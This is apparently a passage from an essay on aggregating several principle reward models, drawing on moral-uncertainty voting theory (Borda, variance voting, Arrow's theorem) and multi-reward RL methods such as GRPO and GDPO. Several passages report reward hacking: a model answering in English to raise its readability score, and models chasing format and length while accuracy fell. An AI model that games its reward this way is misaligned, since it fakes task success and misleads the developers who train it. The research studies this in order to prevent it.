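A scoring rule gives each rank a fixed number of points, multiplies the points by credence and adds them up. All scoring rules satisfy Updating Consistency, for a simple reason. Suppose the credence in theory *k* rises from *c* to *c′* and the other credences shrink in proportion. If *b* stands for an option's points under theory *k* alone, its new total is

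$$B_{\text{new}}(a) = s\,B_{\text{old}}(a) + (1-s)\,b_k(a), \qquad s=\frac{1-c'}{1-c}$$

The new total is an average of the old total and the points under theory *k*, so an option that was ahead of another on both is also ahead on the new total.

This property is useful for tuning principle reward models. If the candidate set stays the same, giving honesty more weight can never replace the selected response with one that the honesty model ranks lower. In the novel example, if the other two principles split the remaining credence equally, B overtakes A once honesty has more than 50%. A weighted sum of raw scores has the same property, so Updating Consistency is a reason to prefer the Borda rule to Condorcet methods, but not a reason to prefer it to a weighted sum. Updating Consistency also guarantees nothing about continued training, because the candidate sets change.

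According to MacAskill and colleagues, scoring rules are the only commonly discussed and plausible voting systems that meet the condition. My Favourite Option is also a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for any other, but they exclude it by requiring every rank to earn more points than the rank below it.

That still leaves many rules, and the choice among them can change the winner. If a developer gave first place 4 points instead of 3 and kept 2, 1 and 0 for the other three places, B would beat A by 2.8 to 2.6.

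MacAskill and colleagues use a condition called Cancellation to narrow the choice to the Borda rule. Under Cancellation, all the options should tie if, for every pair, the decision-maker thinks each option is equally likely to be better than the other. Suppose two theories, each with 50% credence, rank three options X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X. Every pair is evenly split, so all three options must tie. If first place earns *p* points, second place *q* and third place none, X and Z each get *p*/2 and Y gets *q*. They tie only if *q* is half of *p*, so the steps between ranks must be equal. With more options the argument takes more examples, but H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation.

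Young's full theorem doesn't assume a scoring rule. It requires a voting rule to treat all options alike and to elect a lone voter's first choice. If two separate groups of voters would elect some of the same options, the combined group must elect exactly the options that both groups would elect. Only the Borda rule meets these conditions and Cancellation.

Someone might reject Cancellation because Y looks like the best choice in the example. It is second on both theories, while X and Z each risk being the worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring Y for this reason is the ranking equivalent of risk aversion. They think people should by default be risk-neutral when maximizing expected choiceworthiness, so they think the same should hold for ranks. But risk neutrality is a view about how to weigh gains and losses of known size. Applying it to ranks assumes that dropping from first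 to second is as large a loss as dropping from second to third, which a theory that only ranks options does not imply.

In *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, Kelly and Qi (2018) derive the Borda rule from a condition, balancedness, that makes the same assumption easier to see. Suppose one voter ranks X directly above Y and another ranks Y directly above X. If both voters swap the two and change nothing else, balancedness requires the winners to stay the same. Among scoring rules, only the Borda rule guarantees this for a fixed number of voters. The first voter might make the swap at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom, so the two changes cancel only if each step in the ranking is worth the same number of points. The condition therefore treats a swap between the two best responses as mattering as much as a swap between the two worst. A developer who mainly cares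 about keeping terrible responses from users might not agree.

### Tactical voting

The usual complaint against the Borda rule in elections is that voters can manipulate it by exaggerating their dislike of a strong rival. In the novel example, suppose honesty's 40% of the vote belonged to a group of people who wanted B to win. Their sincere ranking is B, A, C, D. If they moved A from second place to last, A's total would fall from 2.3 to 1.5 and B would win with 2.1.

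MacAskill and colleagues argue that this does not matter for moral uncertainty, because moral theories are not agents who could misreport their rankings, and the decision-maker already knows what each theory implies. They use this argument mainly to remove an advantage that voting theorists often see in Condorcet methods, which offer fewer opportunities for manipulation.

The argument applies to reward models if one developer builds them all and honestly tries to represent each principle. It is weaker if different teams or interest groups supply them. A team that wanted plain answers could train its honesty model to rank gentle answers last, which would increase the model's influence even though its credence stayed fixed.

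### The gentle answer as a compromise, and as a defect

A response's Borda total is the sum of its scores in head-to-head comparisons with the other responses. A scores 0.3 against B and 1 against each of C and D, for a total of 2.3. B scores 0.7 against each of the other three, for a total of 2.1. B is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other response, but A has the higher Borda total because it beats C and D by more than B does.

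MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this kind of conflict with a round-robin tennis tournament. One player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to that player by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet method picks the first player as champion, while the Borda rule picks the second. They say it is not obvious which approach is right for moral uncertainty, and conclude only that failing to pick a Condorcet winner is not enough to disqualify a rule.

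A has merit as a compromise because it is never below second place, while B is last on avoiding harm. Condorcet methods can also repeat the mistake that MacAskill and colleagues found in My Favourite Theory, because they always elect a principle's favourite when that principle has more than half the credence. Suppose one principle has 51% of the credence and ranks four responses W, X, Y, Z, while another has 49% and ranks them X, Y, Z, W. W beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so every Condorcet method elects it, although it is last under nearly half the credence. The Borda rule elects X, which is first or second under both principles, with a score of 2.49 to W's 1.53.

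There is also a serious case for B. A developer who had sampled only A and B would return B under any of these rules, including Borda's, which becomes a simple majority vote when there are two options. A takes the lead only because it beats C and D by more than B does, and neither is a serious contender. A's record of never ranking below second can also sound better than it is. A ranks second on honesty with a score of only 0.2, against 0.9 for B, because the other two options are an evasion and a falsehood.

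The result is also close. A ranks three places above B on avoiding harm and one place below it elsewhere, so with credence *h* in avoiding harm, A's lead is 3*h* − (1 − *h*), or 4*h* − 1. A wins only if *h* is above 0.25, and the developer chose 0.3. Whether A is a sensible hedge depends on how bad B's last place is, which ranks alone don't show. If B would disappoint the novelist for a while, the majority for B seems more important, but if B contains dangerous advice, A seems clearly better.

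The Borda rule limits how far the result can depart from the head-to-head comparisons. A Condorcet winner gets more than half of the credence in every comparison, so its total is above average and it cannot come last. Likewise, an option that loses every comparison cannot come first. Tarsney includes both properties in a set that no other scoring rule satisfies in full.

Duncan Black proposed in 1958 to combine the two approaches by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise using the Borda rule. Barberà and Bossert (2025) analyse this rule in *A characterization of Black's voting rule*. B would win in the novelist's case under this rule. But Black's rule is a Condorcet method, so it must violate Updating Consistency in some cases.

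### Equal steps between ranks

The disagreement over A and B comes from treating ranks as amounts. Avoiding harm outweighs the other two principles only because a three-place lead in one ranking counts three times as much as a one-place lead in another. In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney objects that this fails to respect theories that really do only rank options. On Tarsney's view, Borda voting is arbitrary unless the rankings reflect hidden magnitudes.

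In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney argues that choosing one set of numbers to represent a ranking adds information that the theory does not contain. Points of 4, 2, 1 and 0 fit the honesty ranking just as well as 3, 2, 1 and 0, but they lead to a different response to the novelist.

Tarsney admits that the charge of arbitrariness is hard to prove, because a defender can always offer some justification. Equal steps seem more natural than any alternative, and Young's theorem supports them. Without information about the sizes of the gaps, treating them all alike is at least simple. Still, this is a choice about how to act without that information, not a discovery about what the theories imply.

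Other writers defend the rule by accepting that ranks are evidence of magnitude. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that a voting rule should be able to respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Maskin relaxes one of Arrow's conditions just enough to allow this, and shows that only the Borda rule satisfies the relaxed condition along with several other common ones. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) describes a long-standing split between a Borda school, which infers intensity of preference from rank, and a Condorcet school, which looks only at pairwise majorities. Nehring thinks that the Borda approach has severe reliability problems and that the Condorcet approach may use too little information.

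Unlike Kantian ethics, reward models produce numbers before the developer ranks anything, so the developer can check how well equal steps fit. In the novel example, equal steps fit the harm scores perfectly, since 8, 6, 4 and 2 are evenly spaced. They fit the honesty scores badly, since B is far ahead of the other three, which are close together. The Borda rule therefore represents the case against B accurately but understates the case for it. This counts against electing A if the gaps in the honesty scores mean anything, but not if they are mostly an effect of how the developer trained the model.

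MacAskill and colleagues reserve the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. Their case for it therefore applies to reward models only when we can trust the order of the scores but not the spacing between them.

Tarsney raises two further problems for the wider theory that MacAskill built around the rule. The first is how to count options that can be divided in different ways. The second, Tarsney argues, is that the theory as a whole violates Updating Consistency when people are also uncertain about facts and can compare some moral theories but not others. The algebra above still holds for a single Borda vote over fixed rankings, but the violation weakens the claim that any acceptable theory of moral uncertainty must satisfy Updating Consistency.

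### The uncovered set

Tarsney points to voting rules that avoid turning ranks into numbers. One of them is the McKelvey uncovered set, which uses only the outcomes of head-to-head comparisons. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains every option that nothing else covers. (The definition needs a little more detail if some comparisons are tied.)

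In the novel example, A beats C and D, while B beats A, C and D, so B covers A. B also covers C and D, which leaves B as the only uncovered response. The same reasoning applies to any Condorcet winner.

The method handles Tactical Decisions better than the Simpson-Kramer method does. With the original credences, the factory covers the status quo, leaving the factory, the hospital and heavy weapons. After the commander becomes more confident in the thoroughgoing theory, the hospital covers the factory, leaving the hospital, the status quo and heavy weapons. The theory's first choice, the status quo, has replaced its third choice, the factory, which is an improvement by that theory's standards. Moulin's theorem concerns rules that always pick a single winner, so it doesn't directly rule out a method that can return several options.

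The drawback is that the developer may still have to choose among those options. A best-of-*n* system could pick one of them at random, but a training algorithm such as GRPO requires an advantage for every response. It could give all uncovered responses one value and all the others a lower one, but it would then treat all responses within each group alike.

The method also ignores the size of a majority. In the example with credences of 51% and 49%, it returns W, as every other Condorcet method does. A tiny change in credence could reverse every comparison and make X the only member of the set, but it would barely change the Borda totals. That stability gives a developer whose credences are rough guesses a practical reason to use the Borda rule, even if equal steps have no deep justification.

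### Options that a theory cannot compare

A moral theory might not rank all the responses. It might treat candour and kindness as so different that, of two responses, neither is better and they are not equally good. A natural way to extend the Borda rule is to score each response by the number of responses ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, ignoring any that the theory cannot compare with it.

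This can create comparisons that contradict the theory. Suppose a candid response and a kind one are incomparable under a theory. The developer adds a slightly better version of the kind response that is still incomparable with the candid one. The better version gets 1 point, the candid response gets 0, and the original kind response gets −1. The scores now rank the candid response between the two kind ones, even though it is incomparable with both under the theory.

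Similar difficulties arise when rankings are merely incomplete. An AI judge might rank only the best three of eight responses. Terzopoulou and Endriss note in *The Borda Class* that researchers have suggested several ways to extend the Borda rule to such rankings. A developer would have to choose among them.

Approval voting is one way to avoid the problem. Each theory approves or disapproves of each option, and the winner is the option whose approving theories have the highest total credence. A theory can approve of both a candid response and a kind one without ranking them. The method is also simpler than counting ranks.

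It is hard to decide what each principle should approve. In the novel example, if each principle approves only its first choice, B wins by 0.7 to 0.3, and the method is the same as My Favourite Option. If each approves its best two, all three approve A, which wins by 1 to 0.7. A developer could instead set a standard, such as approving any response that contains no falsehood. That works for an AI judge with explicit criteria, but not for a Bradley-Terry reward model. The zero point of its scores is arbitrary, so they can be used to compare the honesty of two responses but not to determine whether either is honest enough.

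Approval voting also records very little of a judge's assessment. A response with a misleading phrase could get the same failing grade as one with a dangerous instruction. *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting* reports that the voting theorists Balinski and Laraki consider two grades too few and want at least three.

### Borda voting over a society's moral views

So far the credences have belonged to one decision-maker. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) propose using Borda voting to let the moral views of many people guide an AI system. They tested the idea on the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas in the Moral Machine, an online survey about how a self-driving car with failed brakes should choose between two groups of potential victims.

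The researchers turned six moral principles into simple instructions. For example, one version of utilitarianism minimized human deaths, another also counted animals, and a contractarian principle protected pedestrians who were crossing legally. They measured how often each person's choices fitted each principle and used the results as credences. They then averaged these credences across everyone to set each principle's share of the 100 seats in an imaginary parliament. Each delegate scored each of the two possible actions 1, 0 or −1, using 0 when the principle gave no clear answer.

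Kuilman and colleagues compared Borda voting with majority voting and My Favourite Theory by counting how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda voting looked better on average, but the counts had a standard deviation of about one principle. They declined to discuss the statistical significance of the difference because they thought doing so would be misleading. The result depended heavily on how they formulated the principles, and they left out virtue ethics because it was too hard to formalize.

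The design also limits what the experiment can show about the Borda rule. With only two options, the Borda rule is majority voting that allows abstentions, so none of the conflicts between Borda and Condorcet methods can occur. The credences are questionable too, since a person can make a choice that fits a principle without believing the principle, and one choice can fit several principles.

Kuilman and colleagues think that work on voting rules is premature while more basic problems remain unsolved. They note that a system might learn to treat anyone halfway across a road as someone crossing legally, and its contractarian votes would then protect the wrong people. Similarly, a principle reward model for honesty could learn to recognize a blunt tone instead. Updating Consistency would still guarantee that raising the model's weight never leads to the selection of a response it ranks lower,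 but the selected response could become less honest.

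## Variance voting: keeping the size of differences

When theories give meaning to the gaps between options but share no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda rule because it throws the gaps away. Their example has two equally likely theories and three options:

| Option | Theory 1 (0.5) | Theory 2 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 90 |
| Z | 0 | 100 |

Y is nearly the best option on both theories, while X and Z are each the worst on one of them. But the two rankings are exact opposites, so all three options tie with one point each under the Borda rule. The Cancellation condition requires that tie, which is defensible when only the order is known. In this example, though, the gap between first and second place is only a ninth of the gap between second and third on both theories.

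Adding the raw numbers would not help, because their units are arbitrary. The decision-maker needs a rule that keeps the spacing within each theory but ignores the theory's unit.

### Lockhart's equal-range rule

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed such a rule in 2000, under the name Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It treats the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. In practice this means putting each theory's values on a scale from 0 to 1:

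$$\frac{CW_i(a) - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Y then gets 0.9, and the other two options get 0.5 each. Lockhart defended the rule as fair competition among theories, comparing it to a democracy that counts every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel.

Sepielli argued in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013) that the rule is arbitrary, because many other rules also treat theories alike. One could, for example, equalize the distance between the average option and the best one. MacAskill and colleagues accept Lockhart's aim of giving each theory what they call "equal say", but argue that equal ranges do not achieve it.

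Their counterexample to equalizing ranges uses a theory that sorts options into two classes. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong and nearly all wrong acts are about equally wrong. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is saving 10 billion lives and the worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If Sophie equalizes the ranges over everything she could ever do, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Her family's lives are a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, so she must not lie. The answer would be the same if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

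The same thing happens on a smaller scale with reward models. Suppose a pass-or-fail check for falsehoods gives four responses a 1 and four a 0, while a graded model gives one response 1, one response 0 and the other six 0.5. Both sets of scores have a range of 1, but two randomly chosen responses differ by 0.57 on average under the check and by only 0.25 under the graded model. At equal credence, the check has roughly twice the influence because it has no middle grades.

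Equalizing the distance from the average to the best option has a different bias. If one principle scores four responses 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, the best response is 0.25 above the average for the first principle and 0.75 above it for the second. Equalizing those distances gives the first principle, which singles out one bad response, three times as much weight as the second, which singles out one good response.

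### Two arguments for equalizing variance

Variance voting equalizes the spread of all the values, not just the extremes. For each theory, the decision-maker subtracts the mean value μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, then takes the credence-weighted sum:

$$V(a) = \sum_i c_i\,\frac{CW_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Statisticians call the standardized values z-scores. If a theory rates every option the same, its standard deviation is zero, so the rule does not rescale its ratings, and the theory has no effect on the choice. In the opening example, Y gets 0.59 and the other two options get −0.30 each.

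The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt supplied the proofs behind two arguments for the rule. One measures a theory's influence by its distance from a uniform theory, which rates all options equally and so never affects a choice. With *n* options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the uniform theories form a diagonal line. Suppose there are two options and a theory values them at −4 and 1. The nearest uniform theory values both at −1.5, their mean, and is about 3.5 away. A theory with values of 3 and 4 is only 0.7 away from the line. In general, the distance is

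$$\sqrt{\sum_a \left(CW_i(a)-\mu_i\right)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma_i$$

All the theories face the same *n* options, so giving them equal distances means giving them equal standard deviations, and therefore equal variances.

The argument assumes straight-line distance. If distance is instead the total size of the changes needed to make all the values equal, the nearest uniform theory gives every option the median value, and equal distance means an equal average deviation from the median. If only the largest single change counts, equal distance means equal ranges, as Lockhart proposed.

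The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways others could vote are equally likely. MacAskill and colleagues ask how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its credence when nobody knows how the rest of the credence is divided. The extra credence switches the choice from one option to another only if the two were almost tied. The chance of a switch is proportional to the gap between the two options on that theory, and so is the gain from switching. The expected gain therefore depends on squared gaps, and the average squared gap between options is proportional to the variance. For theories to gain equally, their variances must be equal.

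Neither argument supports variance alone. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that reasonable versions of the distance argument also support equalizing ranges or deviations from the median, and that reasonable versions of the voting argument also support equalizing the average gap between pairs of options. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments support, and because it follows from the most natural assumptions in each. A collaborator wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because it did not single out one method.

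### The plain answer wins

Standardizing the three sets of scores for the novelist's four responses gives:

| Response | Avoiding harm (0.3) | Honesty (0.4) | Respect for autonomy (0.3) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | −0.28 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| B | −1.34 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| C | −0.45 | −0.57 | −1.34 | −0.76 |
| D | 0.45 | −0.85 | −0.45 | −0.34 |

Variance voting picks B, the plain answer, whereas the Borda rule picked A, the gentle one. The difference comes entirely from the honesty scores. The scores for harm and autonomy are evenly spaced, so standardizing them has the same effect as ranking them, apart from a constant factor. To win, B needs to lead A by 1.34 standard deviations on honesty. Its actual lead is 1.98, but it would have been only 0.89 if the honesty scores were evenly spaced.

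B also wins if the developer equalizes any of the other three measures of spread that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find defensible.

A developer who trusts the size of the score differences in some reward models but not others can combine Borda and variance voting. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest giving Borda scores to theories that only rank options, then rescaling those scores to the same variance as the other theories' values. If the developer uses ranks for honesty and standardized scores for the other two principles, A beats B by 0.18.

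Gao and colleagues point out that with only two candidates, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards keeps the sign of the difference but not its size. Variance voting between A and B alone is therefore a credence-weighted majority vote, just as the Borda rule is.

### The same calculation in training

Researchers who train language models on several rewards have arrived at the same formula. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) modifies GRPO by standardizing each reward within the group of responses before adding the rewards. *GDPO*, from NVIDIA researchers, does the same and also allows a weight on each reward. If the weights are credences, the sum is the variance-voting total for the candidate set.

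Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then standardizes the total. Ichihara and colleagues show why this favours whichever reward varies most. For uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward before adding makes both correlations about 0.71. In the novel example, B's advantage under GRPO was −0.32 or +1.40, depending on the scale of the honesty scores. Its variance-voting total is 0.68 on either scale.

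*GDPO* adds a second normalization, which divides the sums by their standard deviation across the whole training batch of many prompts. The standardized rewards already average zero for each prompt, so this step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same positive number and cannot change the order of the responses. It also keeps the advantages small on prompts where the rewards largely cancel out, whereas GRPO's division within each group would enlarge them. The step is meant to keep updates at a steady size as the developer adds rewards, and some training runs failed to converge without it.

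Ichihara and colleagues tested their method on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those the same models produced before this training. The new method won 69% to 89% of the comparisons, depending on the model, while GRPO won 36% to 66%. With GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by answering in English. When the researchers trained it to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese with GRPO, compared with 5.6% with standardized rewards.

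Most of that advantage disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues fixed the readability reward by adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the new method's translations to the untrained model's 74.0% of the time, against 71.5% for GRPO. In a third test, on following instructions, a general quality score conflicted with a target length. Standardizing barely changed either score. They regard this as the right outcome when rewards conflict, but a method that had learned nothing would have produced similar scores.

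*GDPO* tested its method on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the tool-use test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model earned one reward for correct calls to external tools and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, a small DeepSeek model earned rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, it scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of overlong responses fell from 91.5% before training to 10.8% after GRPO and 6.5% after GDPO.

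Both papers give engineering reasons for standardizing first. Ichihara and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking without tuning each reward by hand. *GDPO* aims for a more detailed training signal. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response passes one more test or two more, while GDPO doubles the advantages when it passes two more. Neither paper tested moral principles as rewards, so the results support variance voting as a stable way to train on several rewards, but not as a fair way to weigh moral views.

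### Later results and criticism

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, used GDPO's method to train models that describe images, with separate rewards for accuracy, completeness and writing quality, and report better results than with GRPO. They also prove that, with the competing responses held fixed, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two responses with the same total reward, however different their strengths. This is a fault only when the total is a poor measure, because if the rewards shared a meaningful unit and had the right weights, responses with equal totals would deserve equal advantages.

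Giving rewards equal influence over how responses to one prompt are scored also does not ensure that they influence the trained model equally. In the *GDPO* mathematics experiments, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and the models quickly learned to write short answers. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. The researchers got better control by granting the length reward only when the answer was correct. With that change, GDPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

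*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in GRPO with fixed, equal weights. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model was perfecting format and length. The paper's remedy, which also works with GDPO, raises the weight of any reward that lags behind, fluctuates or stops improving. This is sensible when every reward is a requirement, but harder to justify when the weights are credences, since a principle would gain votes because the model was failing to satisfy it rather than because anyone had found it more plausible.

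A more basic criticism is that GDPO still merges conflicting rewards before each update. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate version of the model's behaviour for each reward and mix the versions' predictions as the model writes. On two sets of science questions, GDPO scored 3.5 points higher overall than GRPO with summed rewards for one model, 0.1 higher for another and 0.7 lower for a third. Their method scored higher than both for all three models. But their formula for GDPO rescales the sums within each group instead of across the batch, so they may have tested a slightly different method.

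### The loss of stakes

Variance voting within a candidate set preserves the relative sizes of the gaps under a principle, but not their absolute sizes. If B contained something dangerous and scored −100 on avoiding harm instead of 2, the Borda totals would stay the same, but B's lead over A under variance voting would grow from 0.26 to 0.36. The extreme score raises the standard deviation of the harm scores from 2.2 to 45.9, and dividing by this larger number shrinks A's advantage on harm from 2.68 standard deviations to 2.35. Among four responses, no two can be more than 2.83 standard deviations apart, however extreme the scores.

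This is a version of an objection Sepielli made in a 2006 review of Lockhart's book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*. Lockhart's rule treats theories equally even when much more is at stake according to one of them. If the responses to a prompt range from harmless to dangerous but differ in honesty only by a slight exaggeration, honesty still gets its full 40% of the vote under both the Borda rule and variance voting.

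MacAskill and colleagues reply that they use these rules only where theories are incomparable. In that case there is no fact about whether a decision matters more on one theory than on another, so the rules cannot misrepresent one. They argue that even closely related theories can lack a common unit. Utilitarianism values nine extra years of life equally for everyone, while prioritarianism gives more weight to people who have had less. Suppose prioritarian value is the square root of the years lived. Nine more years are then worth 9 on utilitarianism at any age, but on prioritarianism they are worth 1 for a 16-year-old and about 0.54 for a 64-year-old. Matching the theories on the younger person gives an exchange rate of 9 to 1, and on the older person about 17 to 1. A developer who tried to match two reward models on a pair of responses would have the same problem, because the exchange rate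 would depend on the pair chosen.

The reply works for comparisons between theories, but standardizing within each decision also removes comparisons that a single theory supports. On an honesty theory with an interval scale, a serious deception can be a hundred times worse than a slight exaggeration, and that judgment doesn't require comparing honesty with harm. Standardizing separately for each prompt gives the principle the same total influence whether the prompt involves the deception or the exaggeration. Gaps between Bradley-Terry scores also keep the same meaning across prompts, so a developer has at least some information about the prompts on which a principle clearly separates the responses.

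### Votes cast by noise

Variance voting ignores how much is at stake for each principle, which is most harmful when a principle barely distinguishes the candidates or does not apply to the prompt. Scores that differ only in the third decimal place still give the principle a full vote, as they do under rank voting. A principle that scores all candidates equally has no influence, but any difference between its scores, even a random one, gives it the full weight of its credence.

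Suppose that respect for autonomy had no bearing on the four responses to the novelist, and that its reward model ranked them at random. On the other two principles alone, A leads B by 0.5 Borda points. The random ranking, with a credence of 0.3, reverses that lead whenever it puts B at least two places above A, which happens a quarter of the time. Under variance voting, A's lead on those two principles is only 0.01, so the random ranking would put B ahead about half the time.

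The noise also affects how reliably the model learns. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards sets a minimum error for each prompt's training update, which grows as the variance shrinks. All else being equal, a tenth of the variance means ten times the minimum squared error. The proof concerns GRPO's single total reward, but standardizing each principle separately applies the same division to every principle, so each probably has the same weakness.

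Standardizing can still improve on adding raw scores if the noisiest reward also has the widest spread. Ichihara and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 possible actions and three rewards. About 99% of the variation in the widest-ranging reward was noise, and that reward dominated GRPO's updates. Standardizing reduced its influence to roughly that of the other two, and the system found better actions sooner. The noisy reward still had far more influence than its reliability justified.

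### Ties, fixed scales and inapplicable principles

A developer can limit these problems by treating small gaps as ties. One way to choose the threshold is to have each reward model score the same responses several times. If a model's repeated scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors are roughly normal, 95% of the gaps between equally good responses will be smaller than about 2.8*s*. For a model with *s* = 0.01, gaps below 0.028 would count as ties. Because the threshold is in the model's own units, the developer doesn't have to compare principles. But the threshold only screens out differences the model can't detect reliably, so trivial differences can still count if the model scores very consistently.

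MacAskill and colleagues argue that giving principles equal say requires rescaling a ranking with ties to the same variance as one without. If a principle separates one bad response from three equally good ones, rescaling raises its influence by 29%. A developer who introduces ties to reduce a principle's vote should skip the rescaling, because it would partly undo that reduction.

Training software often contains a milder version of the same remedy. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that in GDPO, a small constant ε in the denominator keeps a nearly constant reward from becoming very large when it is normalized. The constant multiplies the reward's influence by σ/(σ + ε), where σ is the reward's standard deviation. For honesty scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498, σ is about 0.0011, so an ε of 0.0001 still leaves the principle with 92%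 of its vote. ε has to be about as large as the model's noise to make a real difference.

Another remedy is to divide each principle's scores by a fixed standard deviation, estimated once from many prompts. A principle then has more influence the more the responses differ on it. If the developer had kept the original standard deviation of 2.2 for the harm scores, the dangerous version of B would have lost to A by more than 13 points. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed scales in their translation experiment. They found no reward hacking, and the results were only slightly worse than with their main method. They concluded that a reasonable scale mattered more than standardizing within each group, but warned that the right scale differs between kinds of text, which can make training unstable.

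Ecoffet and Lehman, who took variance voting from moral philosophy, also chose a scale that covers more than a single decision. They normalize each theory by its expected variance across all the steps in an agent's series of choices. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord likewise prefer a broad version of the rule, although *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively favours a narrow one.

The simplest way to handle a principle that does not apply at all is to set its weight to zero. The developer should decide this once for the whole prompt, not separately for each response. Szabo and Modgil prove that if credences can vary freely with the action, maximizing expected choiceworthiness can select an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory assigns two actions values of 8 and 9, and another assigns them 1 and 2. If only the first theory counts when judging the first action, and only the second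 theory counts when judging the second, the first action wins by 8 to 2, even though both theories rank it lower. This cannot happen if the weights are the same for every response to a prompt.

After removing a principle, the developer can scale up the remaining credences so they sum to one again. This never changes which response wins, but if training uses the weighted sums directly, it makes the updates larger for prompts with few relevant principles.

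## What Arrow's theorem rules out

Every rule described so far gives awkward results in some cases, and there are limits to how far a better rule could avoid them using only rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed five conditions that each look modest and proved that no such rule can meet them all.

### The five conditions

Arrow's framework has a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite group of voters. The aim is a rule that turns any combination of the voters' rankings into one pooled ranking. With principles as the voters and responses as the options, the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* are:

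- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the pooled ranking is complete, so it compares every pair of responses, and transitive. If X is at least as high as Y, and Y is at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
- Pareto: if every principle ranks X above Y, so does the pooled ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the pooled order of X and Y depends only on how each principle orders X and Y.
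- No dictator: there is no principle that the pooled ranking follows every time that principle prefers one response to another.

With three or more responses and at least two principles, no rule satisfies all five conditions. The proof doesn't depend on what the rankings represent, so it also covers one decision-maker with several criteria or several moral theories. How much the theorem matters depends on whether the conditions are reasonable in the case at hand.

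For reward models, independence is the Arrow condition most likely to be dropped, because the other four are hard to give up. It would be strange to overrule a unanimous judgment, and a dictator would defeat the purpose of having several principles. A developer also has to choose the rule before the reward models have scored the responses. Arrow required an unrestricted domain for a similar reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, we need the procedure before we know what the preferences are. GRPO also needs a complete and transitive order, because it gives every response a numerical advantage, and any method that gives each response a number produces such an order.

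### Why the conditions conflict

MacAskill and colleagues describe a case called Hiring Decision that shows where the trouble starts. A manager must choose between a single mother who has no other options for work, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young Black man from a poor background who does have other options. The manager has credence in three theories, which favour compassion, qualifications and benefit to society respectively:

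| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 0.3 | Mother | Graduate | Young man |
| Non-consequentialism | 0.3 | Graduate | Young man | Mother |
| Consequentialism | 0.4 | Young man | Mother | Graduate |

The rankings and credences match the earlier X, Y and Z example, so they produce the same cycle, in which the mother beats the graduate, the graduate beats the young man, and the young man beats the mother. MacAskill and colleagues think the young man is the right choice, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the one that puts him first has the most credence.

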